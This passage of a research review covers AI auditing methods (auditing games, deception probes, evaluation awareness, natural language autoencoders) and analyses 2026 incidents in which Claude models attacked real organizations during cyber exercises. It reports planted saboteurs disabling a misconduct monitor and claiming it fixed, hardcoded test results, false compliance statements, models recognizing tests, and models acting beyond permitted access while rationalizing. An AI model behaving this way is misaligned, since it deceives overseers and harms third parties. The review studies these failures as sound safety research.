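The three best tools use only the model's outputs. In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a user. The helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. Without the helper, the agent barely benefited from text completion, partly because it never tried the tool in two thirds of the audits that offered it.

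Five of the tools were internal. Two steered the activations, and a sparse autoencoder listed active features. The logit lens translated activations from a middle layer into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. The fifth, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

The internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training. They changed it by about one point on conversation-trained models with the same concealment training. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 for conversation-trained ones. Sheshadri and colleagues borrowed the idea of training on documents from Marks and colleagues, so the internal tools may have done well in the earlier game partly because the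 model learned its objective from documents.

Internal tools helped most with a model trained on documents to be skeptical of AI regulation. An auditing agent that could only converse with the model found this skepticism in 1 of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent succeeded in 8, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about AI policy. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14. It succeeded in 15 when it could choose how the model's replies began, with the aid of a helper, which requires no access to the model's internals.

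Sometimes a tool found the right evidence and the agent still missed the behavior. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder listed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. No internal tool helped with the model that flatters Anthropic researchers. When the agent had that model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who worked at Anthropic, which exposed the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 audits of the versions with weaker concealment training.

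Steering the models toward honesty hurt the audits. The steered models often admitted to misconduct they had not been trained to commit, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads.

These scores are detection rates, reported without a false-alarm rate. All 56 models have a planted behavior, and nine wrong guesses do not lower the agent's score. False alarms would matter a good deal in a real audit. Cooney and colleagues questioned the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B about four of the AuditBench behaviors, none of which it had been trained to have. It falsely confessed on 17.5 to 20 percent of the questions.

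### Three saboteurs and two clean models

An Anthropic test from January 2026 did include clean models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the company's routine pre-release audit would detect a model working against the company. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it from auditors. When asked to repair a crashing program that monitors AI systems for misconduct, one of them made the program's detection functions return nothing and reported the problem fixed.

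An automated agent tested the three saboteurs and two harmless models, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge whether each model was a saboteur. He judged all five correctly, putting the probability above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each harmless model.

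The automated agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three flawed models. The agent had found clear sabotage by the other two and almost always flagged it in its notes on individual transcripts. But the harmless models also behaved erratically at times, and the few transcripts that showed the sabotage had little effect on the averages. Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning or bizarre behavior.

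Bowman worked from transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and didn't need their activations. This is good evidence that a behavioral audit can catch open sabotage, even when it is rare. Two of the saboteurs committed blatant sabotage in under 1 percent of responses on one set of ordinary coding tasks. The audit is much weaker evidence about sabotage that looks like honest mistakes. Treutlein and colleagues point out that catching such sabotage might require comparing a model's average performance across many tasks, which their automated agents don't yet do well.

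### Probes that look for lies

An auditor has time to read only a small share of a model's transcripts, so a detector that could check every answer would be useful. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues proposed one in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained a linear probe on the activations of a model instructed to be either honest or deceptive. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they then tested the probe on cases where the model deceived without being told to, for example about insider trading.

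The probe reportedly detected at least 96 percent of lies, with a threshold meant to give false alarms on 1 percent of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe averages its scores over all the words in an answer, but the code set the threshold using the scores of single words. When the threshold was set using whole answers, detection on a role-playing test fell from 96 to 73.2 percent. The original threshold was evidently too low and must have given false alarms on more than 1 percent of honest answers.

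Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, then tested this probe and others on models trained to lie. One of their models believes that its user is a woman. If the user asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", it uses the feminine form of the verb, but if the user asks whether it knows their gender, it says no. They scored each detector by

balanced accuracy = ½ × (detection rate + 1 − false-alarm rate),

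so a probe that never raises an alarm scores 50 percent. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median of 85 percent when ordinary models lied on instruction and 52 percent on the models trained to lie. A probe that reads the activations after the follow-up question "did you lie?" fell from 81 to 65 percent. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 82 percent on the trained liars, but this comparison is unfair, because Cooney and colleagues had selected training examples in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

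Part of the drop comes from the threshold. AUROC, a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still separated lies from honest answers to some extent, but a threshold chosen using ordinary answers was no longer at the right level.

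A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8 percent of the cases at a false-alarm rate of 2 percent and only 18.9 percent at 1 percent. The agents ran on Gemini, while the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed their transcripts. The probe therefore detected something in the text, and its performance is only weak evidence of what happened inside Gemini.

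A detector's results depend as much on the kind of lie as on the threshold. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, covers several kinds of lie, and Cooney and colleagues report that earlier detectors scored near chance on many of them. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tests seven types of probe on four of the benchmark's datasets. The table shows results for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, about two thirds of the way through its layers. The last two columns are for probes that read the activations after a follow-up question about deception.

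| The model's lie | Lies detected, ordinary probe | AUROC, ordinary probe | AUROC, follow-up probe trained on other lies | AUROC, follow-up probe trained on the same lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a false claim about itself | 99% | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 10% | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a question about dangerous knowledge | 76% | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
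| Denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0% | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The detection rates look better than they are. Lowering a threshold can only add detections, so the AUROC can't be less than the detection rate times the share of honest answers that the probe leaves alone. Rearranged, this gives

false-alarm rate ≥ 1 − AUROC / detection rate.

The probe flagged at least 14 percent of the honest answers for the first kind of lie, and it must have flagged more than half of them for the third. In the last row, it scored honest answers higher than lies 87 percent of the time, perhaps because the lie is a cautious refusal and the honest answer admits to dangerous knowledge.

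The last column shows that the activations distinguish lies from honest answers within each dataset, even where a probe trained on other lies fails. This doesn't prove that they contain a general signal for lying. In two of the datasets the lie is always a denial, so a new probe could score well just by detecting denials. Some labels are also doubtful. When Cooney and colleagues checked Llama's answers to the dangerous-knowledge questions with another model, that model's results differed from the benchmark's answer key for 34 percent of the supposed lies.

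*Rift* (2026), by contrast, reports that a probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.000, and that probes also transferred between model families and between role-play and a bluffing game. The researchers had asked for all of these lies, so the models may share a representation of lying on request. Training probes for particular kinds of deception has helped inconsistently. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the probe built for a given kind was among the three best at detecting it in 8 of 16 cases.

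When a probe fails to detect a lie, it may also be that the model isn't lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might produce the sentence by reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They therefore checked their own models for hidden beliefs, but only through written reasoning and further behavior, so their labels are not certain either.

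### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

Researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly training the model on a single theme. A flaw that arose in ordinary training would come from much larger and more varied data, and might leave fainter traces in the activations. If so, success in an auditing game would overstate how well the same tools work on real models. Sheshadri and colleagues raise this concern about their own benchmark.

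Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They trained small language models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the quirk appeared about equally often, and then trained other models on the original models' answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in the original models but only 16.3 percent of the time in the models trained on their answers. The oracles also did poorly when the researchers had mixed the quirk into the model's normal training data, which is probably closest to how a real flaw would arise. The models had only about a billion parameters, but because the quirk appeared about equally often across methods, most of the difference must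 come from how it was planted.

Planted flaws can also be harder to find than they should be, because the extra training damages the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 models from the same collection. The better a model had kept its general knowledge, the more clearly the logit lens revealed its quirk, with a rank correlation of 0.76. An auditing game could therefore understate how well some internal tools work and overstate how well others do.

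Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviors that models already had, rather than planting them, and found their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether such edits would change the behavior. Giving it activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a tool that describes activations in plain language did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier auditing games.

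That is the most direct evidence for the objection, but the task differed from the one in AuditBench. The transcript already showed the odd behavior, so the tools had to help explain it. In AuditBench, the tools helped mainly when they pointed the auditor to a topic it had not thought of. The activation-describing tool's output almost always mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but it described one as causing the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered. An auditor who didn't know where to look might still have found those descriptions useful.

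The best reply to the objection is that auditors can count their misses only when the flaws are known. An audit of an ordinary model produces a list of what the auditor found, but no one can tell how much is missing from it. Planted flaws also set a minimum standard, because there is not much reason to trust a tool on harder cases if it can't find a flaw even under favorable conditions. The damage that Wang and colleagues measured makes this argument weaker for the logit lens. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models made in many different ways, including the ones that proved hardest to read.

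Success on planted flaws has carried over to real models at least in part. One of Anthropic's auditing agents, which tests models only through conversation, found 7 of 10 planted behaviors and also found unplanted ones in Claude 4 before its release. We don't know how many it missed, but later audits have missed some. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and pointed to several minor instances of misaligned behavior that the company's assessment had not caught.

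## What current language models say, do and represent internally

Unlike the organizers of an auditing game, who know which flaw they planted, researchers studying a model that has had only ordinary training have no known answer to check their conclusions against. They have to judge the model from its statements, its actions and its internal activity. The statements include the reasoning that current models write out before they answer or act.

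What a model says can differ from what it does and represents internally, even in a trivial task. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, for a random odd number. When its instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, the model almost always gave an even number. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one. This difference shows that the formula affected its answers, although it never mentioned the reward. When the researchers translated its activations into text, they found references to the reward and to a possible test. The effect depended on the size of the reward and did not seem to occur on Anthropic's public service.

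### Recognizing a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is probably in a test. It matters because a safety test is informative only if the model would act the same way outside it. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and the testers check whether it blackmails the engineer. A model that doesn't may also refrain from blackmail outside a test, or it may have refrained only because it noticed that the story looks staged.

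Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but finding none is weak evidence that the model can't recognize a test. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether three Claude models would sabotage safety research. In its simulated AI company, the models considered the possibility of a test much less often than in an earlier simulator, and none sabotaged the research. But when the researchers asked models to distinguish records of safety tests from records of real use, the models could still do so reliably. The models seem to have recognized the tests by their tasks, because they could not reliably distinguish ordinary coding tasks run in the same simulator from real use.

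A direct question has the same weakness as a probe. It shows what the model can work out when asked, which may be more than it worked out during the task. It also depends on the model answering honestly. UK AISI later found no spontaneous sabotage by Claude Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.7 either, but could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognized the tests.

### Turning activations into text

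Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic built a tool to look for unstated awareness in a model's activations. The tool, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations from a single position in a text and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and produces an estimate of the activations. Training rewards the pair for a close match, which the researchers measure as the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction explains. Always returning the average activations would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

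This score doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score went up. The researchers therefore first trained the verbalizer on summaries by another Claude model, which had read passages of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. This stage alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4 and kept the text readable, but it also means that the verbalizer starts from a Claude model's guesses about what such a model would represent. Because the verbalizer is a full language model, it could also infer things that the activations do not contain, which a linear probe is much less able to do.

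The researchers checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Many of the details are wrong, however. For a passage about Korean royal history, the text named a historical source that was not in the passage. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighboring positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore sensibly read the output for repeated themes. But they could measure these error rates only for claims about the passage, because a claim that the model suspects a test cannot be checked against the original text.

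Interventions give better support in a few cases. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text for the odd-number task and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. Steering the model by the difference between them made odd answers much more common, and a random direction of the same size had less effect. The edit did not mention odd answers, so the NLA had probably found information that the model was using. They also changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text for an unfinished couplet, and the model switched its rhyme about half the time. This is weaker evidence, because putting "mouse" in the text may have just made that word more likely.

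An NLA also helped researchers find out why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's text described the user as a native speaker of that language well before the model switched. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

### How often models recognize a test without saying so

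To measure unstated awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random positions in each of the model's responses and generated an NLA text for each position. Another model classified each text by whether it referred to a test. Its labels matched those of two of the researchers on 97 percent of the 186 texts they had labeled by hand. The team counted a transcript, the record of one run, as "aware" if at least one of its 50 texts was classified as referring to a test.

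Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports signs of test awareness in 16 percent of runs in a test of destructive behavior while coding, although the model never voiced suspicion during that test. The rate was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and under 1 percent in ordinary conversations with users. The rate measured with NLAs was above 5 percent in ten of 16 tests, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

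A transcript counts if just one of its 50 texts is flagged, so these figures are hard to read as probabilities. If the judge wrongly flagged one text in a thousand, and its errors were independent, then 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 percent, of transcripts would contain a false alarm. Likewise, flags on only about 0.35 percent of positions would produce a rate of 16 percent. The researchers took 4 percent as their approximate noise level because they found awareness in 2 of 50 transcripts of real programming work. Both were conversations about designing tests.

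The method can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected this suspicion. The NLA texts did not mention a test even at positions right next to the written suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare one set of tests with another.

The comparisons mostly came out as expected. Rewriting the prompts of 11 tests to sound more natural lowered the NLA rate or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance. In one rewrite, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Steering the model toward evaluation awareness raised the NLA rate in all six tests where the researchers tried it, and steering away lowered it. Unlike the rewriting result, the steering result is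 partly circular, because the researchers had taken the direction from prompts that told the model it was in a test. Adding that direction put test-related activity into the model for the NLA to detect.

"Awareness" may also mean different things in different tests. Some of the texts for SWE-bench mentioned the benchmark by name. A model can recognize the format of a famous problem set, as it can recognize a sonnet, without behaving any differently. The NLA rates show that information about testing is probably present, but intervention studies are needed to determine whether it influences the model.

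### Steering awareness down

In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model in September 2025, Anthropic describes weakening the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness and repeating some of the safety tests. The model misbehaved more often in some of them. So part of its good behavior in those tests depended on something in that activity, and the original scores probably made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

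The steering direction might represent a general suspicion of odd requests rather than a belief about being in a test, and a model with less suspicion might behave worse in any setting. To check this, researchers could apply the same steering during ordinary work that nobody would mistake for a test. If the model became more careless there too, the direction would carry more than evaluation awareness. This experiment, too, would need a comparison with random directions of the same size.

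The researchers computed a direction from the difference between Opus 4.6's activations on a prompt that said the model was being tested and on a similar prompt that did not. They subtracted this direction at every layer, at strengths up to a tenth of the typical size of the activations, and the model generally stayed coherent. In three of nine alignment tests, both stated and unstated awareness of being tested fell steadily as they subtracted more. In the other six, awareness was already close to zero before steering.

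This check matters when steering leaves misbehavior unchanged, because if the model showed no awareness to begin with, the steering had nothing to remove. In the three tests where awareness fell, the drop confirms that the steering reached its target, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' analysis measured awareness, not misbehavior. Even if awareness fell and behavior stayed the same, some doubt would remain, because the NLA samples only 50 positions and had already missed suspicions that the model wrote down.

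### Features labeled as concealment

In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a more troubling mismatch, in which the model wrote comments that looked benign while features that researchers had labeled as concealment were active inside it.

A feature's label is a short description, written by a researcher or a model, of what tends to activate it. A feature that is active when a character in a novel hides a letter and when a program hides a file might reasonably be labeled "concealment". It could then be active because the model is hiding something, because its task involves hidden files, or because a comment does not match the code beside it. Researchers also usually examine transcripts in which the model's behavior already seemed suspicious, but among thousands of features, a few with sinister labels may be active in any transcript.

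A case from Opus 4.6 shows how such a label could mislead. Researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA text referred to deception, but only at the position where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered a discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate analysis of which features influenced the answer supported this conclusion by showing that the model had computed 491 before it used the calculator.

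Another Mythos Preview case is harder to dismiss. The model was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one anyway and added a line to its program declaring that it had not. The false declaration is visible in the program, so the evidence of misconduct does not depend on the NLA. The NLA text described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, but nobody can check that motive against the transcript.

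Transcripts of similar tasks in which the model had nothing to hide would provide better evidence about the concealment features. If the features were just as active there, the label "concealment" would be too narrow. If they became active only before misleading comments, and weakening them made the comments more candid, the label would be much better supported.

### What Claude believed during the cyber tests

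In 2026, what a model believes became part of a dispute over real incidents. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The models had been doing exercises that required them to find a piece of secret data on a simulated network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

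Anthropic wrote that the models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise, and it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. For Claude Mythos 5, the main support for this was the model's written reasoning. Early in its run, Mythos 5 considered that the internet might be real and wrote that its plan would be unacceptable if so. It then argued that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026, and carried out the plan.

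On September 9, Anthropic said it was no longer confident in that account and should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. It now described the behavior as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. Most of the new evidence came from replaying all or part of the run under different conditions.

Researchers took each piece of information that Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed it, on its own, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79 percent of this information came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly called the evidence real in only 1 percent of its steps, described it as simulated in 72 percent, and not addressed the question in the rest.

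Bias explains only part of this gap. The original model's instructions said that it was offline, and anyone who trusted them would need a lot of evidence to conclude otherwise. But as evidence accumulated, it should have outweighed the instructions. Suppose the instructions justified odds of 99 to 1 that the internet was simulated, and each new piece of evidence was twice as likely if the internet was real. After ten independent pieces, the odds would be 1,024 to 99, or about 10 to 1, that it was real. Over nearly 1,900 steps, Mythos 5's stated view instead moved toward the internet being simulated.

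The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88 percent of its answers. The rate then dropped to about 15 percent, and was near zero when the model carried out the harmful step. The model admitted possible harm more often when the researchers promised that the operators wouldn't read the answer (27 percent, compared with 13). When it had admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions 7 percent of the time.

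In the most informative experiment, researchers added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead with the plan stayed at about 45 percent. Over this range, then, what the model said about its surroundings had little or no influence on what it did.

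Stronger evidence did change the model's behavior. When the data included an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems the task covered stopped the model 90 percent of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40 percent of the time when the model had taken three more turns after reading it. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity made it more likely to continue.

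### How much of the new evidence was internal

Anthropic also examined the activations from the Mythos 5 run, and the results were consistent with those of the replays. In 44 (19 percent) of the 234 steps where the model called its environment simulated, NLA texts indicated that something was real, but the surrounding reasoning contained no such doubt. A second tool compares activations with those that typically come before a given word. It found traces of words such as "perhaps" in 11.6 percent of positions where the model described a simulation, compared with 8.2 percent in similar passages.

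Anthropic calls these findings inconclusive on their own, which seems right. When the model had opened a genuine payment page, the NLA text described a real payment page. That text could reflect a hidden belief that the internet was real, or it could describe a page that looked real. Running the same count on simulated exercises would help distinguish these explanations. If "real" appeared in the NLA texts for 19 percent of those steps too, the figure would not be evidence of hidden doubt.

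The NLA texts for the model's answers to follow-up questions have a similar problem. In 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless, the texts repeatedly described it as rationalizing. But the model was then writing an argument for continuing, so a phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarize what it wrote. Anthropic points this out and says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its internal tools, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting such reasoning and answers.

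The internal evidence therefore supported the revision but was not the reason for it. Even without that evidence, the replays would support the revision, because in them Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real and went ahead just as often. The replays don't prove that the model secretly knew the truth. It could have sincerely reached a bad conclusion, or whether the target was real could have made no difference to it. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning.

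### Two other models in the same incidents

An internal research model had looked better in July because it stopped after recognizing a real company. Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism, but the single transcript had made a rare outcome look typical of the model. When researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5 percent of cases. If every ten steps gave it an independent chance to stop, it would have stopped within a hundred steps about 43 percent of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued almost indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

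For this model, though, a stated belief did affect behavior. It backed off every time the researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the situation was real, and never when the inserted sentence said that the internet was simulated. This result isn't directly comparable with the one for Mythos 5, because the sentence was in the model's own reasoning, where it may carry more weight than evidence from outside.

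Claude Opus 4.7 never claimed to be in a simulation. It said that its target was a real company in 89 percent of its answers, and that it had permission to access the company's system in 75 percent. When given more evidence that the company was real, it still acted against the target in about 67 percent of replays, compared with 69 percent without that evidence. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23 percent, nearly all of it limited to reading, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Its statements about permission were therefore a fair guide to what would stop it, even though it withdrew them as soon as someone asked who had granted the permission.

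Written reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because it concluded from the reasoning that no real harm was possible. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about half. With the internal research model, however, the monitor found nothing wrong when it saw only the actions, and it caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm.

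### UK AISI's replay

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident that also took place that July, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs of a UK AISI cybersecurity exercise. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, the model tried to get the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

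This time internet access was intentional. UK AISI was also more careful than Anthropic had been about what the model believed, writing in August that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage of written reasoning in which the agent decided that the software platform was probably "genuinely real", but the agent apparently then treated the developers there as part of the exercise.

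In October, UK AISI published a replay of the incident in a simulated copy of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. The accompanying paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), reports that the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper also reports similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

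This rules out the simplest explanation, that the model attacked only because nobody had told it the target was real. It also shows that how a model answers a question about harm can poorly predict what it will do. A tester who only asked Mythos 5 whether such an attack was harmful would often have received a reassuring answer.

The replay does not show why the model attacked despite the information it was given. The model may not have believed the information, and it would have been right, since the replay was a simulation. It may have accepted that the person was real and attacked anyway. Or it may be able to judge the harm when asked, but not use that judgment while working on the task. All three would produce the same attack rate and the same answers. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this,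 which fits the first explanation. But the September assessment had shown that the stated conclusion of such reasoning may have little to do with what the model does.

UK AISI's result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a plain statement about the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from continuing by its original route. The exercises and the wording differed, and the timing may have differed too. Anthropic placed its statement immediately before the decision, and its own experiment with reminders showed that such a statement quickly lost its effect. If Mythos 5 read about the real person many steps before it attacked, both results could easily be right. Repeating the replay with the same sentence placed different numbers of steps before the attack would test this.

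The two organizations also disagree about why newer models attacked less often in the replays. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the dispute is over whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. In its September assessment, Anthropic had found a similar improvement in its own simulated exercise, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

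Evaluation awareness could raise or lower the attack rate in the cyber exercises. A model that suspects a test may behave better, which is the concern with the blackmail test, but in the cyber exercises models used that suspicion as a reason to go ahead. Repeating the exercise with evaluation awareness steered down in the newer models would help show which effect is stronger. If attacks became more common, some of the improvement would be due to the models recognizing the test. The 31 and 33 percent figures would overstate how often these models attack targets they believe are real if attacks became rarer.

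## Which evidence should support a safety claim

Measuring the drop in attacks by newer Claude models more precisely won't show whether better training or recognition of tests caused it. Someone has to find an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. The same is true when an internal tool and a behavioral test seem to disagree about a model. A researcher can work through such a conflict in six steps:

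1. State the exact claim and the inputs it covers.
2. Check that both methods address that claim.
3. Check each method's controls.
4. Find a prediction on which the two accounts differ.
5. Run that test, as an intervention if possible.
6. Report what remains unexplained.

Suppose a company wants to claim that its coding agent never reports a failed software test as passed. In 500 trial tasks, the agent reported every failure, but a probe for concealment was active during 60 of those reports.

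The claim is too broad to test, so the company should first say which software and which tools it covers. The trial is relevant if its tasks resemble that work. The probe may not be relevant at all, since the agent may represent concealment only because the software it is repairing hides files. Hu and colleagues make the difference between represented and used information one of their five principles for research on model internals.

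Another of their principles is to treat the object of study, whether a neuron, a direction or a circuit, as a guess about where to look. Researchers could still decode details of a task from the prefrontal cortex after excluding the neurons that individually responded to those details. Finding no sign of concealment in the agent's individual neurons would therefore be only weak evidence that the agent was concealing nothing.

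As controls, the researcher should run the probe on honest reports about software that hides files and on some reports known to be false. The behavioral test also needs a control, such as adding false reports to see whether the grader catches them. Results can also depend on choices that researchers don't usually consider part of the finding. Hu and colleagues point out that the outcome of activation patching varies with how researchers alter the input and score the output. They also cite evidence that separately trained sparse autoencoders may learn different individual features even when the larger spaces those features occupy are similar. Researchers should therefore repeat a finding about one feature labeled "deception" with a second autoencoder before basing a safety claim on it.

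Suppose both methods pass. The agent may be honest, with the probe responding to hidden files. Or it may hide failures only when it thinks nobody can check, and it behaved well in the trial because it could see that the system logged every result. To help distinguish these explanations, the researchers can give the agent tasks in which logging appears to be off but they secretly keep a log. If the agent now lies, the company can't make its claim. The researchers can then weaken the direction that the probe reads. If the lies become rarer, and weakening a random direction of the same size has no such effect, the direction probably contributes to them. If the agent doesn't lie, the honest explanation is better supported, but the agent may have guessed that someone was still watching, and the researchers should report that possibility.

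A single intervention is often not enough. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice, whose brains show activity in both halves before a planned movement. Each half might maintain this activity alone, the halves might hold spare copies, or they might depend on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity recovered quickly. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the end of the waiting period. Evidently, either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. The researchers could not have shown this by silencing only one half.

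A similar question is open about a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues described it as having several unrelated meanings. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire, who had worked on the curve detectors, argued in a post in October 2026 that a neuron of this kind detects a V shape that cats and cars share. Responses to ordinary photographs of cats and cars fit both accounts. If the neuron detects a V shape, it should respond strongly to a bare V on a white background and weakly to a cat with its V-shaped lines edited out. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch, and results on pictures like these would answer him better than more examples of cats and cars.

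### When agreement counts

Agreement between methods can mislead. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske recommended measuring several traits with several methods, because two measurements made in the same way can agree for reasons unrelated to the trait. Two questionnaires may both score someone as anxious because that person ticks "yes" to everything. In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt made the general point that a result that several methods detect deserves more confidence only if the methods could fail independently, and that people often overlook a flaw the methods share.

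The unit counts and shape-bias scores for image networks shared such a dependence, since both used style transfer. With language models, the shared part is often another language model. Claude models graded much of the testing in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks from Claude Mythos Preview. If the graders had the same blind spots as the model, or covered for it, many tests would have failed together. Anthropic's researchers therefore spent tens of hours reading transcripts themselves. They chose a substantial minority of these at random, by text search or by other methods that did not depend on the graders' scores, which is essential because someone who reads only what a grader flagged can't discover what it overlooked. The researchers did not find many important misses.

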